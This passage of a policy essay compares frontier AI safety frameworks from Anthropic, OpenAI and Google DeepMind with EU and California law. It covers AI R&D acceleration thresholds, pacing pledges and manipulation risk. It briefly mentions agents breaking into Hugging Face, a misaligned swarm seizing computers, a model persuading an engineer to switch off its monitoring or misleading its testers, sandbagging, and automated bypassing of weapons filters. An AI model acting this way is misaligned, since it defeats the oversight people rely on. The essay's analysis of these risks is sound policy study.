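Anthropic defines the fourth threshold by the damage that very fast research could do. The threshold covers fields in which rapid progress could threaten international security or cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power", such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. This is a structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, because a state may feel threatened by a rival's sudden advance even if everyone in both countries uses AI lawfully and every model follows its instructions.

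The industry-wide recommendations for this threshold, however, consist of three arguments about other dangers. A developer should show that no users, including teams backed by leading states, will become much more likely to cause a catastrophe, and that none of its own employees will either. It should also show that its models have not acquired dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. The first two arguments concern misuse, and the third concerns misalignment.

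Suppose a developer makes all three arguments successfully. Its model then designs cheap batteries, better robots and a missile defence system for an elected government, all within a year. A neighbouring state concludes that its own missiles will soon be useless and considers using them while it still can. The recommendations would not have required the developer to slow down, or even to describe this danger. The structural risk determines when Anthropic wants stronger safeguards, but those safeguards address misuse and misalignment.

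Stronger defences against misuse and misalignment are a sensible response to Anthropic's other worry, that faster AI research would make "all of the threats listed above" develop very quickly. A developer could hardly prove that its model would not disturb the balance of power, and governments are better placed to reassure other countries that feel threatened. Anthropic's argument about employees also covers more than ordinary misuse, because it wants controls that bind everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". If they worked, these controls would make it harder for a company's leaders to seize power with their own model, a danger that fits none of Google DeepMind's four areas. But they do not help when the company and its customers are acting lawfully.

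Anthropic doesn't explicitly exclude the remaining part of the risk, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It writes that its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts address concerns other than catastrophic risks, and that separate documents will deal with any legal duties the scaling policy doesn't cover. A war that began over a shift in power would be a catastrophe by Anthropic's own definition, so it belongs in the scaling policy rather than in the Usage Policy or the societal impacts research. The scaling policy's table has a threshold for this risk but no remedy.

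### When progress has doubled

Anthropic so far tests for only one of the fields that might upset the balance of power, AI research. It considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. The threshold is also met if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress that is plausibly due to AI doing much of the research and seems likely to accelerate further. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise have expected, and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.

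Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of it into one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, one year brings a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, rather than the 18 that comes from doubling 9. More generally, if progress runs *r* times as fast, the yearly gain is 9 to the power of *r*. That is about 17 for *r* = 1.3 and 729 for *r* = 3, so a modest error in estimating the rate makes a large difference to the gain.

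AI could also double researchers' output without crossing the threshold. If engineers can prepare twice as many experiments but have no more computers to run them on, progress will less than double. In version 3.4 Anthropic also ruled out a case in which AI only makes up for a slowdown. If good ideas became so scarce that progress would have halved without AI, and AI kept it steady, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, even though AI had doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would otherwise have been. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might well continue instead of accelerating. A company could therefore come to depend on AI for most of its research without reaching the threshold.

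It was soon unclear whether Anthropic's models met this definition. According to the public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report, AI had sped up the company's research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reported that the private version expressed less confidence about this, and that METR had calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

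METR had also spent months examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and notes that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders therefore cannot check the estimate properly. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the public version that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

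On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this with Anthropic's safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier. In that report, the company did not consider the model itself to have met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the report concerns a single model and the investor statement concerns the direction of the company's research.

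Meeting the threshold triggers the measures in the fourth row of the table but does not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. Anthropic's promise to delay if it is clearly ahead probably does not apply either, because leading American developers are seldom more than a few months apart. Anthropic must also arrange an outside review if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information readers need to judge the risk, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

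### Whether Anthropic weakened a promise

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. Many people took this to mean it would pause if necessary. GovAI's main objection to version 3.0 is that without this commitment, Anthropic is more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the commitment would have caused a scandal, but Anthropic will attract much less attention if it publishes a report admitting that the risk is high and justifying its decision to carry on anyway.

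Anthropic's earlier commitment was weaker than it looked. In 2023 the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version of the policy, it widened this exception to cover cases where any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and GovAI faults Anthropic for letting people believe that the commitment was binding.

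Anthropic answered the charge that it had weakened its policy by saying it had rejected an easier option, which was to keep the old structure and define the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always comply. It said this would have undermined the policy's purpose. It also kept all its existing safeguards and added two duties. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report, which covers some models that it uses only internally and explains why the benefits justify the risks. It must also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals and grade itself on them.

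One of those goals was to develop an internal method for getting past the filters on biological and chemical weapons. It had to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* say the company met this goal with an automated system on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was specific enough that Anthropic could have failed to meet it, which makes it more useful than a promise of "adequate" safeguards. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, a weakness that GovAI sees in the new mechanisms generally.

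GovAI ended up more positive than it began, mainly because it thought the Roadmap and the Risk Reports made Anthropic more transparent and partly compensated for the lost commitment. Its most telling criticism is that, whatever competitors did, Anthropic could still have promised a minimum number of staff for the safety goals, or required board approval before releasing its most capable models. GovAI also argued that if the difficulty is collective action, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation than it was in early 2026.

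### Amodei's case for slowing down

In January, Dario Amodei called even a substantial slowdown of AI "fundamentally untenable". In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's scaling policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although its row on sabotage by misaligned models might cover some of them.

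Amodei also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could hardly deceive anyone or act by themselves. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models have the relevant faults, and he thought studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give independent evaluators employee-like access to check whether it kept its commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. The other two require the cooperation of other companies or governments, as do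 the industry-wide recommendations in the scaling policy.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race it proposed to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on everyone's speed tends to favour the leader, which is a reason for someone other than the leader to set it.

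On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed, whereas OpenAI had asked Congress to override state rules on the same risks. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed with Amodei on this point, and also that obeying the new rules should not shield a company from lawsuits.

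The table lists the principles beside similar things Anthropic already does. The details of the proposals come from Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026), ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) and CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does |
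|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assessments of commercial models and of training runs inside the company | Publishes Risk Reports |
| Testing and auditing | Compulsory tests by government agencies or organisations they license | Lets outside groups such as METR review some of its work |
| Embedded evaluators | Independent evaluators with employee-like access | Has given such access to METR, SecureBio and Accenture |
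| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model helps to improve the next one | Will wait 14 days, as an experiment |
| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment beyond certain thresholds without matching safeguards, or a cap on computing power for AI research | Has delayed the training of its next model |

### Three delays and a waiting period

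Amodei announced several delays at once, and news reports sometimes confused them. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, with no set end date, until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse. It had also restricted its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. The six-week delay in the headlines applies to pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic moved pretraining from November to January to improve its security and alignment work, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then.

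Anthropic was also moving more than a hundred employees from model development to safety and security work, having moved dozens in earlier months. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem worried about the cost, since the shares closed almost 16 per cent higher that day, although other news may have contributed.

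Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day wait almost laughably short. He supposed that Anthropic might need six more generations of models to go from the start of self-improvement to a critical level of ability. Six 14-day waits would delay that by at most 84 days, and probably less, because staff can keep working with older models. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 360 to 540 days.

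The collective-action argument explains the difference between the two figures. If a company is three months ahead, a 90-day wait uses up its whole lead in one generation, while a 14-day wait leaves most of it. If a law imposed the same wait on every American developer, none would lose ground to another. So 14 days is roughly what Anthropic is willing to do alone, while Amodei thinks the problem requires 60 to 90.

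### How much of the hand-over Anthropic takes back

The scaling policy leaves the pace of the industry to other developers and governments. Since September Anthropic has taken back part of that task, through steps that bind it to different degrees. Only the embedded evaluators are a standing commitment. The waiting period is an experiment that Anthropic can shorten or abandon, although Amodei said it might also get longer. The delays apply to particular models and do not oblige Anthropic to delay later ones. Amodei hopes to formalise these steps over time, but Anthropic had written none of them into the Responsible Scaling Policy when it updated the policy's web page two days after his essay.

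The delays still weaken the February argument if it is read as ruling out any pause by one company alone. Anthropic had suggested that a developer that paused while others carried on might make the world less safe, yet nine months later it held back a model without waiting for other developers to do the same. A short pause is consistent with the argument, since the company loses only part of its lead. But the argument doesn't establish how long a pause would be too long, so it can't by itself justify promising no pause at all.

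Amodei relies on Anthropic's example to influence other companies. He calls this a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's good practices because they compete for staff and customers. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Such pressure might spread embedded evaluators, which barely reduce a company's lead. It is less likely to spread a 90-day wait, because a rival that refuses to copy it gains three months. Mowshowitz adds that a company that leads in order to set an example also pushes the others to race faster. Amodei acknowledges that tension, and admits that setting an example still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead.

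Even a binding speed limit would address only part of what the fourth threshold describes. Amodei wants the extra time mainly for alignment, security and better safeguards, though he also mentions public debate about how society uses AI. The government in the missile example would still get its new defences some months later, and its neighbour could use those months to negotiate or prepare an attack.

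## Persuasion and manipulation: a risk that some frameworks drop and others keep

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but it also published the criteria by which it chooses risks. Outsiders can therefore work out which criterion persuasion might fail, and which other risks would fail it too. When Anthropic later removed nuclear weapons from its scaling policy, GovAI found no explanation for the change.

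Persuasion can be a misuse, misalignment or structural risk. A political party that uses a model to deceive voters, against the developer's rules, is misusing it. A model that talks an engineer into switching off its monitoring is misaligned. If most people get their news from three or four AI assistants that happen to frame events in the same way, public debate may become narrower without anyone intending it, which is a structural risk. Tracking a model's ability to persuade gives a company a warning sign for all three cases, while looking only for deliberate manipulation by users will catch the first and may miss the other two.

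### What OpenAI tracked in 2023

In the first version of its framework, OpenAI (2023) tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act autonomously. Strong persuasion normally takes a lot of human work, such as a long conversation or a polished podcast, whereas a model can produce it with almost none. OpenAI therefore rated models by the kind of human persuasion they could match.

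| Level | What the model can match or do | Why OpenAI drew the line there |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little effect |
| Medium | An opinion piece from a reputable news source, or a conversation with an ordinary person | It would help scammers, biased journalists and campaigns as much as a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
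| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | It would be a powerful weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and could develop it further only if it rated high or lower. A persuasion rating above medium could therefore have blocked a model's release on its own. But OpenAI called its levels speculative, and testers would have struggled to recognise a "country-wide change agent" from the definition.

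In an example with invented numbers, a party wants to talk to two million undecided voters. If canvassers earn $20 an hour and have ten conversations an hour, each conversation costs $2 and the campaign costs $4 million. With a model, at one cent per conversation, the same campaign costs $20,000. If the conversations win over one voter in a hundred, the party gains 20,000 votes, which could decide a close election. The lower cost means that a small group with no volunteers could afford a campaign that only a large party could run before.

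### The five criteria and OpenAI's reasons

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced a filter. OpenAI now tracks an ability only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable chain of causes from the ability to a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
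- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm as soon as it occurs, or there is no feasible way to remedy it.

Three groups of abilities met OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Persuasion is not among them, nor is it among the "Research Categories" that OpenAI created for abilities that do not meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. Those categories are acting for long periods without direction, deliberately underperforming on tests, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and helping with nuclear or radiological weapons.

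OpenAI explained the removal in one paragraph. It wrote that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level" and that the framework was for harms that met its definition of severe. It also wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not say which criteria they failed to meet.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists other rules that would cover the risk instead. One is the Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave and prohibits using them to manipulate political views. OpenAI also restricted the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigated misuse such as covert influence operations. It cited its role in C2PA, a coalition that develops standards for recording where a picture or video came from, and its support for state bills on the same subject in Florida and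 California.

These measures work better against some forms of persuasion than others. A label helps a viewer who comes across a forged video of a candidate, but it does little for a voter who already knows they are talking to an AI system and changes their mind anyway. The ban on campaigning applies to the party with two million voters to reach, but OpenAI can enforce it only if it detects the violation. None of the measures sets a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would hold back a model.

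### Applying the criteria

The table applies the five criteria to persuasion and, for comparison, to job loss, a structural risk. The judgements are not OpenAI's.

| Criterion | Persuasion | Job loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Met: a campaign of false advice could lead thousands of people to refuse a vaccine during an epidemic | Met: employers replace staff with AI |
| Measurable | Partly met: experiments can record changes of mind, but results differ between subjects | Doubtful: tests show which tasks a model can do, but not how many employers will let it do them |
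| Severe | Depends on the outcome: deaths in an epidemic could qualify, but a manipulated election might not | Met, if lost wages count as economic damage |
| Net new | Met, because of the scale and the low cost | Probably met, because of the scale |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Disputed: opinions usually change slowly and can change back | Not met: losses build up over years, and governments can pay benefits or retrain people |

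Job loss can easily be large enough to meet OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. If a million people each lose $60,000 a year, they lose $240 billion in four years. Yet job loss would still fail OpenAI's criteria, because those four years give a government time to respond. Most structural risks would fail for the same reason, since they usually develop slowly. Together, the criteria exclude nearly all structural risks, even though they don't mention them and each criterion looks neutral.

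The filter's purpose is sensible, because blocking a model's release is a drastic step that makes most sense when nobody could repair the damage afterwards. Shah and colleagues had a similar reason for leaving structural risks out of Google DeepMind's plan. But a slow harm can also become permanent, and it passes OpenAI's filter only if somebody can show in advance that no remedy will be feasible.

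Persuasion is less clear-cut. OpenAI's reference to its definition of severe harm suggests that persuasion did not meet the severity criterion. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found only one technical explanation, that the harm is neither instantaneous nor irremediable. He traced this test to Meta, and OpenAI confirms in a footnote that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria.

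Whether persuasion fails a framework's criteria also depends on how one describes the outcome. The same campaign could be described as changing voters' opinions, which is a gradual process that a good argument might reverse, or as putting a candidate who would have lost into office, where he or she cancels the next election. The events in the second description happen on particular days, and there may be no remedy.

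OpenAI applied a looser standard to AI self-improvement than to persuasion. It began to track self-improvement separately because the risk was "potentially irremediable" and the consequences were hard to predict. Persuasion at the old critical level could meet that standard too, since a model that can convince almost anyone of almost anything might do lasting damage that nobody could specify in advance.

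The criteria cannot explain why persuasion is missing from the Research Categories, because those categories are for abilities that fail the criteria. They include nuclear weapons, even though OpenAI cannot fully study their development outside a classified setting. Persuasion is easier to study, since researchers can recruit ordinary volunteers. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that oversees the framework, receives regular reviews of the Research Categories and considers whether they call for a change of policy. OpenAI said it would keep studying how persuasive its models are, but persuasion is no longer guaranteed this regular review.

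### Whether persuasion can be left to society

Mowshowitz had considered the inclusion of persuasion one of the best things about the 2023 version, because other developers' frameworks lacked it. He agrees that society has to deal with much of the problem, and that a harm people can correct later deserves less priority. But he objects that a very persuasive AI system could prevent that correction, because the people it had persuaded would see nothing to correct. It might even convince its testers that it was not especially persuasive. He thinks this danger begins well below the old critical level, and suspects that OpenAI had only ordinary, reversible persuasion in mind.

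His argument works well for the upper levels, because a government cannot organise a response if a model has persuaded its ministers not to respond. The argument is much weaker at the level of a newspaper opinion piece. Opponents can publish their own pieces using their own models, and OpenAI's investigations and usage rules seem a proportionate answer. The 2023 version allowed for this difference by letting OpenAI release models rated medium but not those rated high. When OpenAI removed the whole category, it also removed the upper levels, where its reasons for removal apply least.

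In 2023, OpenAI's persuasion category included tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information). Version 2 moved social engineering under acting for long periods without direction, and deception under undermining safeguards. OpenAI therefore still studies whether a model could trick an employee into revealing a password or mislead the people supervising it. Version 2 kept the parts of persuasion closest to cyberattacks and misalignment, but dropped the effect on elections and public opinion.

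Mowshowitz also regretted the loss of the search for "unknown unknowns". In 2023 OpenAI called its list of catastrophic risks "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep looking for others. He reads version 2 as saying that OpenAI will now revise the framework once such risks become known. That makes the filter more important, because OpenAI will track a new danger only if it is plausible and measurable.

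### Manipulation returns in a legal document

Thirteen months later, the risk reappeared in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written to satisfy California's law and the European Union's Code of Practice. The Code names harmful manipulation as a risk to assess. OpenAI defines it as risks from "the strategic distortion of human behavior", such as influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. This is narrower than the 2023 persuasion category, which included any content that changed people's beliefs, even an honest opinion piece.

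The chapter on risk tiers has headings for four risks. OpenAI describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous ability for each of cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

Monitoring can detect misuse that is visible only across many requests. A single request for a letter to a newspaper about a new bypass is harmless, but an organisation that requests 5,000 such letters, each in the name of a different invented resident, is running an influence operation. Testing the model before release would show only that it writes good letters, whereas monitoring could detect the 5,000 requests. But monitoring starts when the model is already in use, and OpenAI can monitor only its own services, so thieves who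 copied the model's weights could run the same campaign unobserved. Testing would also help OpenAI decide how much monitoring a model needs.

The lack of tiers also affects release decisions. OpenAI promises not to release a model if the remaining risk, including the risk of manipulation, is unacceptable. It decides what is acceptable by reviewing the tiers for each risk, but manipulation has none. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks but is still developing a way to assess manipulation.

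The two documents apply at the same time. The table compares them for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity in September 2026.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks | Legal duties in California and the European Union |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
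| Cyberattacks | Safeguards during development as well as before release | The top tier has nearly the same definition as Critical; the remaining risk must be acceptable before release |
| Manipulation | No threshold | A recognised risk without tiers, which OpenAI prefers to address by monitoring after release |

The Preparedness Framework visibly affected how OpenAI handled the risk of cyberattacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes encrypted copies of the model, stricter isolation, monitoring whenever it used tools, and alignment tests that it had to pass before employees could use it. If Astra had also been as persuasive as a country-wide change agent, the 2023 rules would have barred OpenAI from releasing it until safeguards brought the rating down to medium. Version 2 would have required nothing further. The governance framework would have required OpenAI to consider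 the risk, but allowed it to decide that monitoring was enough.

OpenAI may yet change this, since it announced in August 2026 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that models were approaching or reaching the most dangerous levels in the framework. OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), calls for a broader approach built on monitoring, alignment and security. It does not mention persuasion, and all the changes it describes are about models that hack, deceive or escape their restrictions.

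### Google DeepMind adds what OpenAI dropped

The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research (Google DeepMind, 2024). Version 3 added harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion.

The addition was a "Critical Capability Level", Google DeepMind's term for a capability threshold. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) write in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that a model reaches this level if people could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations over the course of interactions with it, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. In Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a company representative said that Google DeepMind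 was tracking this ability and had developed new tests for it with human participants.

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports nine such studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers recorded each participant's attitude to a subject. Participants then read material that did not involve AI, talked to a model with no instruction to manipulate them, or talked to a model instructed to manipulate them. Afterwards the researchers recorded their attitudes again and observed their choices, for example in a simulated investment or when picking a dietary supplement. They also counted how often the models used manipulative tactics, and found that the models did so most often when instructed to.

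The models were least effective on health, and success in one field did not predict success in another. This is a problem for a single scale like the one OpenAI used in 2023, because a model might rate high on investments and low on health. King also warns that laboratory behaviour does not necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere. The studies show that developers can measure manipulation, but not yet how well the measurements track severe harm, as OpenAI's criterion requires them to. Such studies are also slower and more expensive than automated tests. OpenAI wanted tests that could keep up with more frequent releases, so it may have been less inclined to track persuasion.

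King distinguishes manipulation, which exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses to trick people into harmful choices, from persuasion that uses facts and evidence to help people make choices in their own interest. By this distinction, the party with two million voters to reach would be manipulating them if its model frightened them with false stories, but not if the model gave each voter only true and relevant arguments, even though the party would still gain 20,000 votes for $20,000. OpenAI's 2023 scale would have counted both campaigns.

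Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) kept manipulation as a form of misuse, alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. It also introduced lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. These cover weapons of mass destruction and misalignment, but not manipulation. A model that could swing a town's mayoral election would probably have to become much more persuasive before it reached the framework's threshold for manipulation.

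Before releasing a model that reaches the critical level, Google DeepMind must judge that its safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable, and support this with a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough. It may take other companies' models into account, reasoning that a release adds little risk if similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public. This is true of one release, but if three companies each relax their safeguards because the other two have done so, all three end up with weaker ones, much as the companies in the testing example ended up with two weeks of tests. The Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI make a similar adjustment if it announces the change, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and keeps its own safeguards stricter than the rival's.

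*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of GovAI's team, welcomes that the company, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, has not written a separate document for legal purposes. This matters for manipulation because the risk is in the same framework that governs releases. The analysis also finds the governance section thin, because the section does not say who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. Outsiders therefore cannot tell who would decide that a model had become too manipulative.

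Because Google DeepMind classes manipulation as misuse, its threshold is about people who use a model against others. It doesn't cover the case where three or four assistants all frame the news in the same way, because no such user is behind them. Structural risks appear in version 3.1 of the framework only as one of several ways in which AI that speeds up AI research could lead to severe harm. The framework's scope is therefore much the same as that of the company's 2025 paper, except that it also includes one kind of social harm, manipulation.

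### Meta, xAI and the Shanghai framework

METR's comparison of December 2025 listed loss of control for xAI but not for Meta, whose framework had helped to shape OpenAI's criteria.

The widest scheme is a Chinese framework published in 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation. It divides risks into misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a report that applies the framework to current models, has a chapter on persuasion and manipulation, alongside chapters on cyberattacks and strategic deception.

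| Framework | Misuse | Loss of control | Manipulation | Systemic or structural risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Yes | Partly, through self-improvement and the Research Categories | No | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, without tiers | No separate category |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Yes | Yes, under misalignment | Yes, as misuse | Only as a possible result of faster AI research |
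| Meta, as METR listed it in December 2025 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as one of four categories |

OpenAI's governance framework and the Shanghai framework use "systemic risk" differently. In OpenAI's, it is a legal term for serious harm from the most capable models, which can include harm caused by a single terrorist using a chatbot. The Shanghai framework treats systemic risk as a separate category from misuse.

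Naming a risk category is also easier than testing for it. An earlier edition of the Shanghai report covered only three of the framework's four categories, although it examined seven areas, including biological and chemical risks, self-replication and collusion between AI systems.

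## Whether laws and agreements take up what the documents hand over

The developers' documents leave at least four large problems wholly or partly to governments: the race between developers, the loss of work and income, the concentration of power, and the gradual loss of human agency as people hand more decisions to AI.

Handing over a problem achieves something only if a binding rule covers it. By December 2026 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on frontier AI. The White House had signed a voluntary accord with six companies, and Britain's prime minister had proposed an international compact.

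### The European Union's open list

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". These risks are specific to the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely, harming public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks this duty up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

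The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did, must still comply with the Act. Signing is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Signatories must always assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. None of these is a problem that the developers hand over, though two are related to problems that they do. Manipulation could help a party or a government to concentrate power. The Code defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which is different from the gradual loss of human agency. The definition would not cover a tax authority that can still shut its model down but has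 nobody left who can do its work without AI.

The Code also requires companies to identify other systemic risks. A company starts by listing risks that could stem from its model, using the five kinds of harm in the Act. Examples in an appendix include risks to economic security and democratic processes, and risks from the concentration of power. The company must consider past incidents, similar models and any relevant information it has received from the EU's AI Office. It then examines the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic. For each systemic risk, it must write scenarios, estimate the risk and judge whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must add safeguards and assess the risk again.

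In principle, this duty could cover three of the four problems. The Code suggests market analyses and forecasts of general trends as sources of information, and one of its recitals calls for companies to extrapolate current rates of adoption. If a company did this before releasing a model that can do most of a bookkeeper's work, it might find that several hundred thousand bookkeepers could lose their jobs within three years, and list the loss as a risk to economic security. It could also list concentration of power, because the appendix mentions it. AI companions that displace genuine relationships might count as a risk to public health.

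Racing is much harder to fit under the Code, because the Code covers risks "stemming from the model". In the testing example, the three companies cut their tests to two weeks because of pressure from their customers and from one another, not from their models.

Even where the duty applies, the company itself decides whether a risk is systemic and proposes the criteria for calling it acceptable. OpenAI's chapter on risk tiers, for instance, covers only the four risks that the Code specifies. The available safeguards are also poorly suited to a problem like unemployment. A company can train a model to refuse questions about nerve gas, but it can't sell a bookkeeping model that refuses to do bookkeeping. Releasing the model gradually would give bookkeepers more time but wouldn't replace their lost income.

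The experts who led the drafting wanted to narrow the duty further. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they urged the Commission to apply the obligations only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers and reasonably feared that the Act's threshold of 10^25 computing operations would soon cover hundreds of models. But their reading would exclude many of the slow harms that the wording lets in, because such harms usually come from widespread use of ordinary models. If a cheap two-year-old model can already do bookkeeping, for example, the loss of bookkeeping jobs is not specific to the frontier, and a company could leave it off the list.

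They also warned that the AI Office had too few staff and nobody assigned to monitor the frontier of AI development. This matters more for the open-ended duty than for the four specified risks. An official can easily see that a company has skipped cyberattacks, but to object that it has skipped the concentration of power, someone must first work out how that particular model might concentrate power. The Commission has grounds to object, because it has described systemic risk broadly. In a press release quoted by ASIS International, it gave "risks to fundamental rights and safety" as examples.

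### California's single incident

California's SB 53 has a much more precise definition. Besides its thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, it covers only foreseeable and material risks in which a frontier model contributes materially to the harm by doing one of the following:

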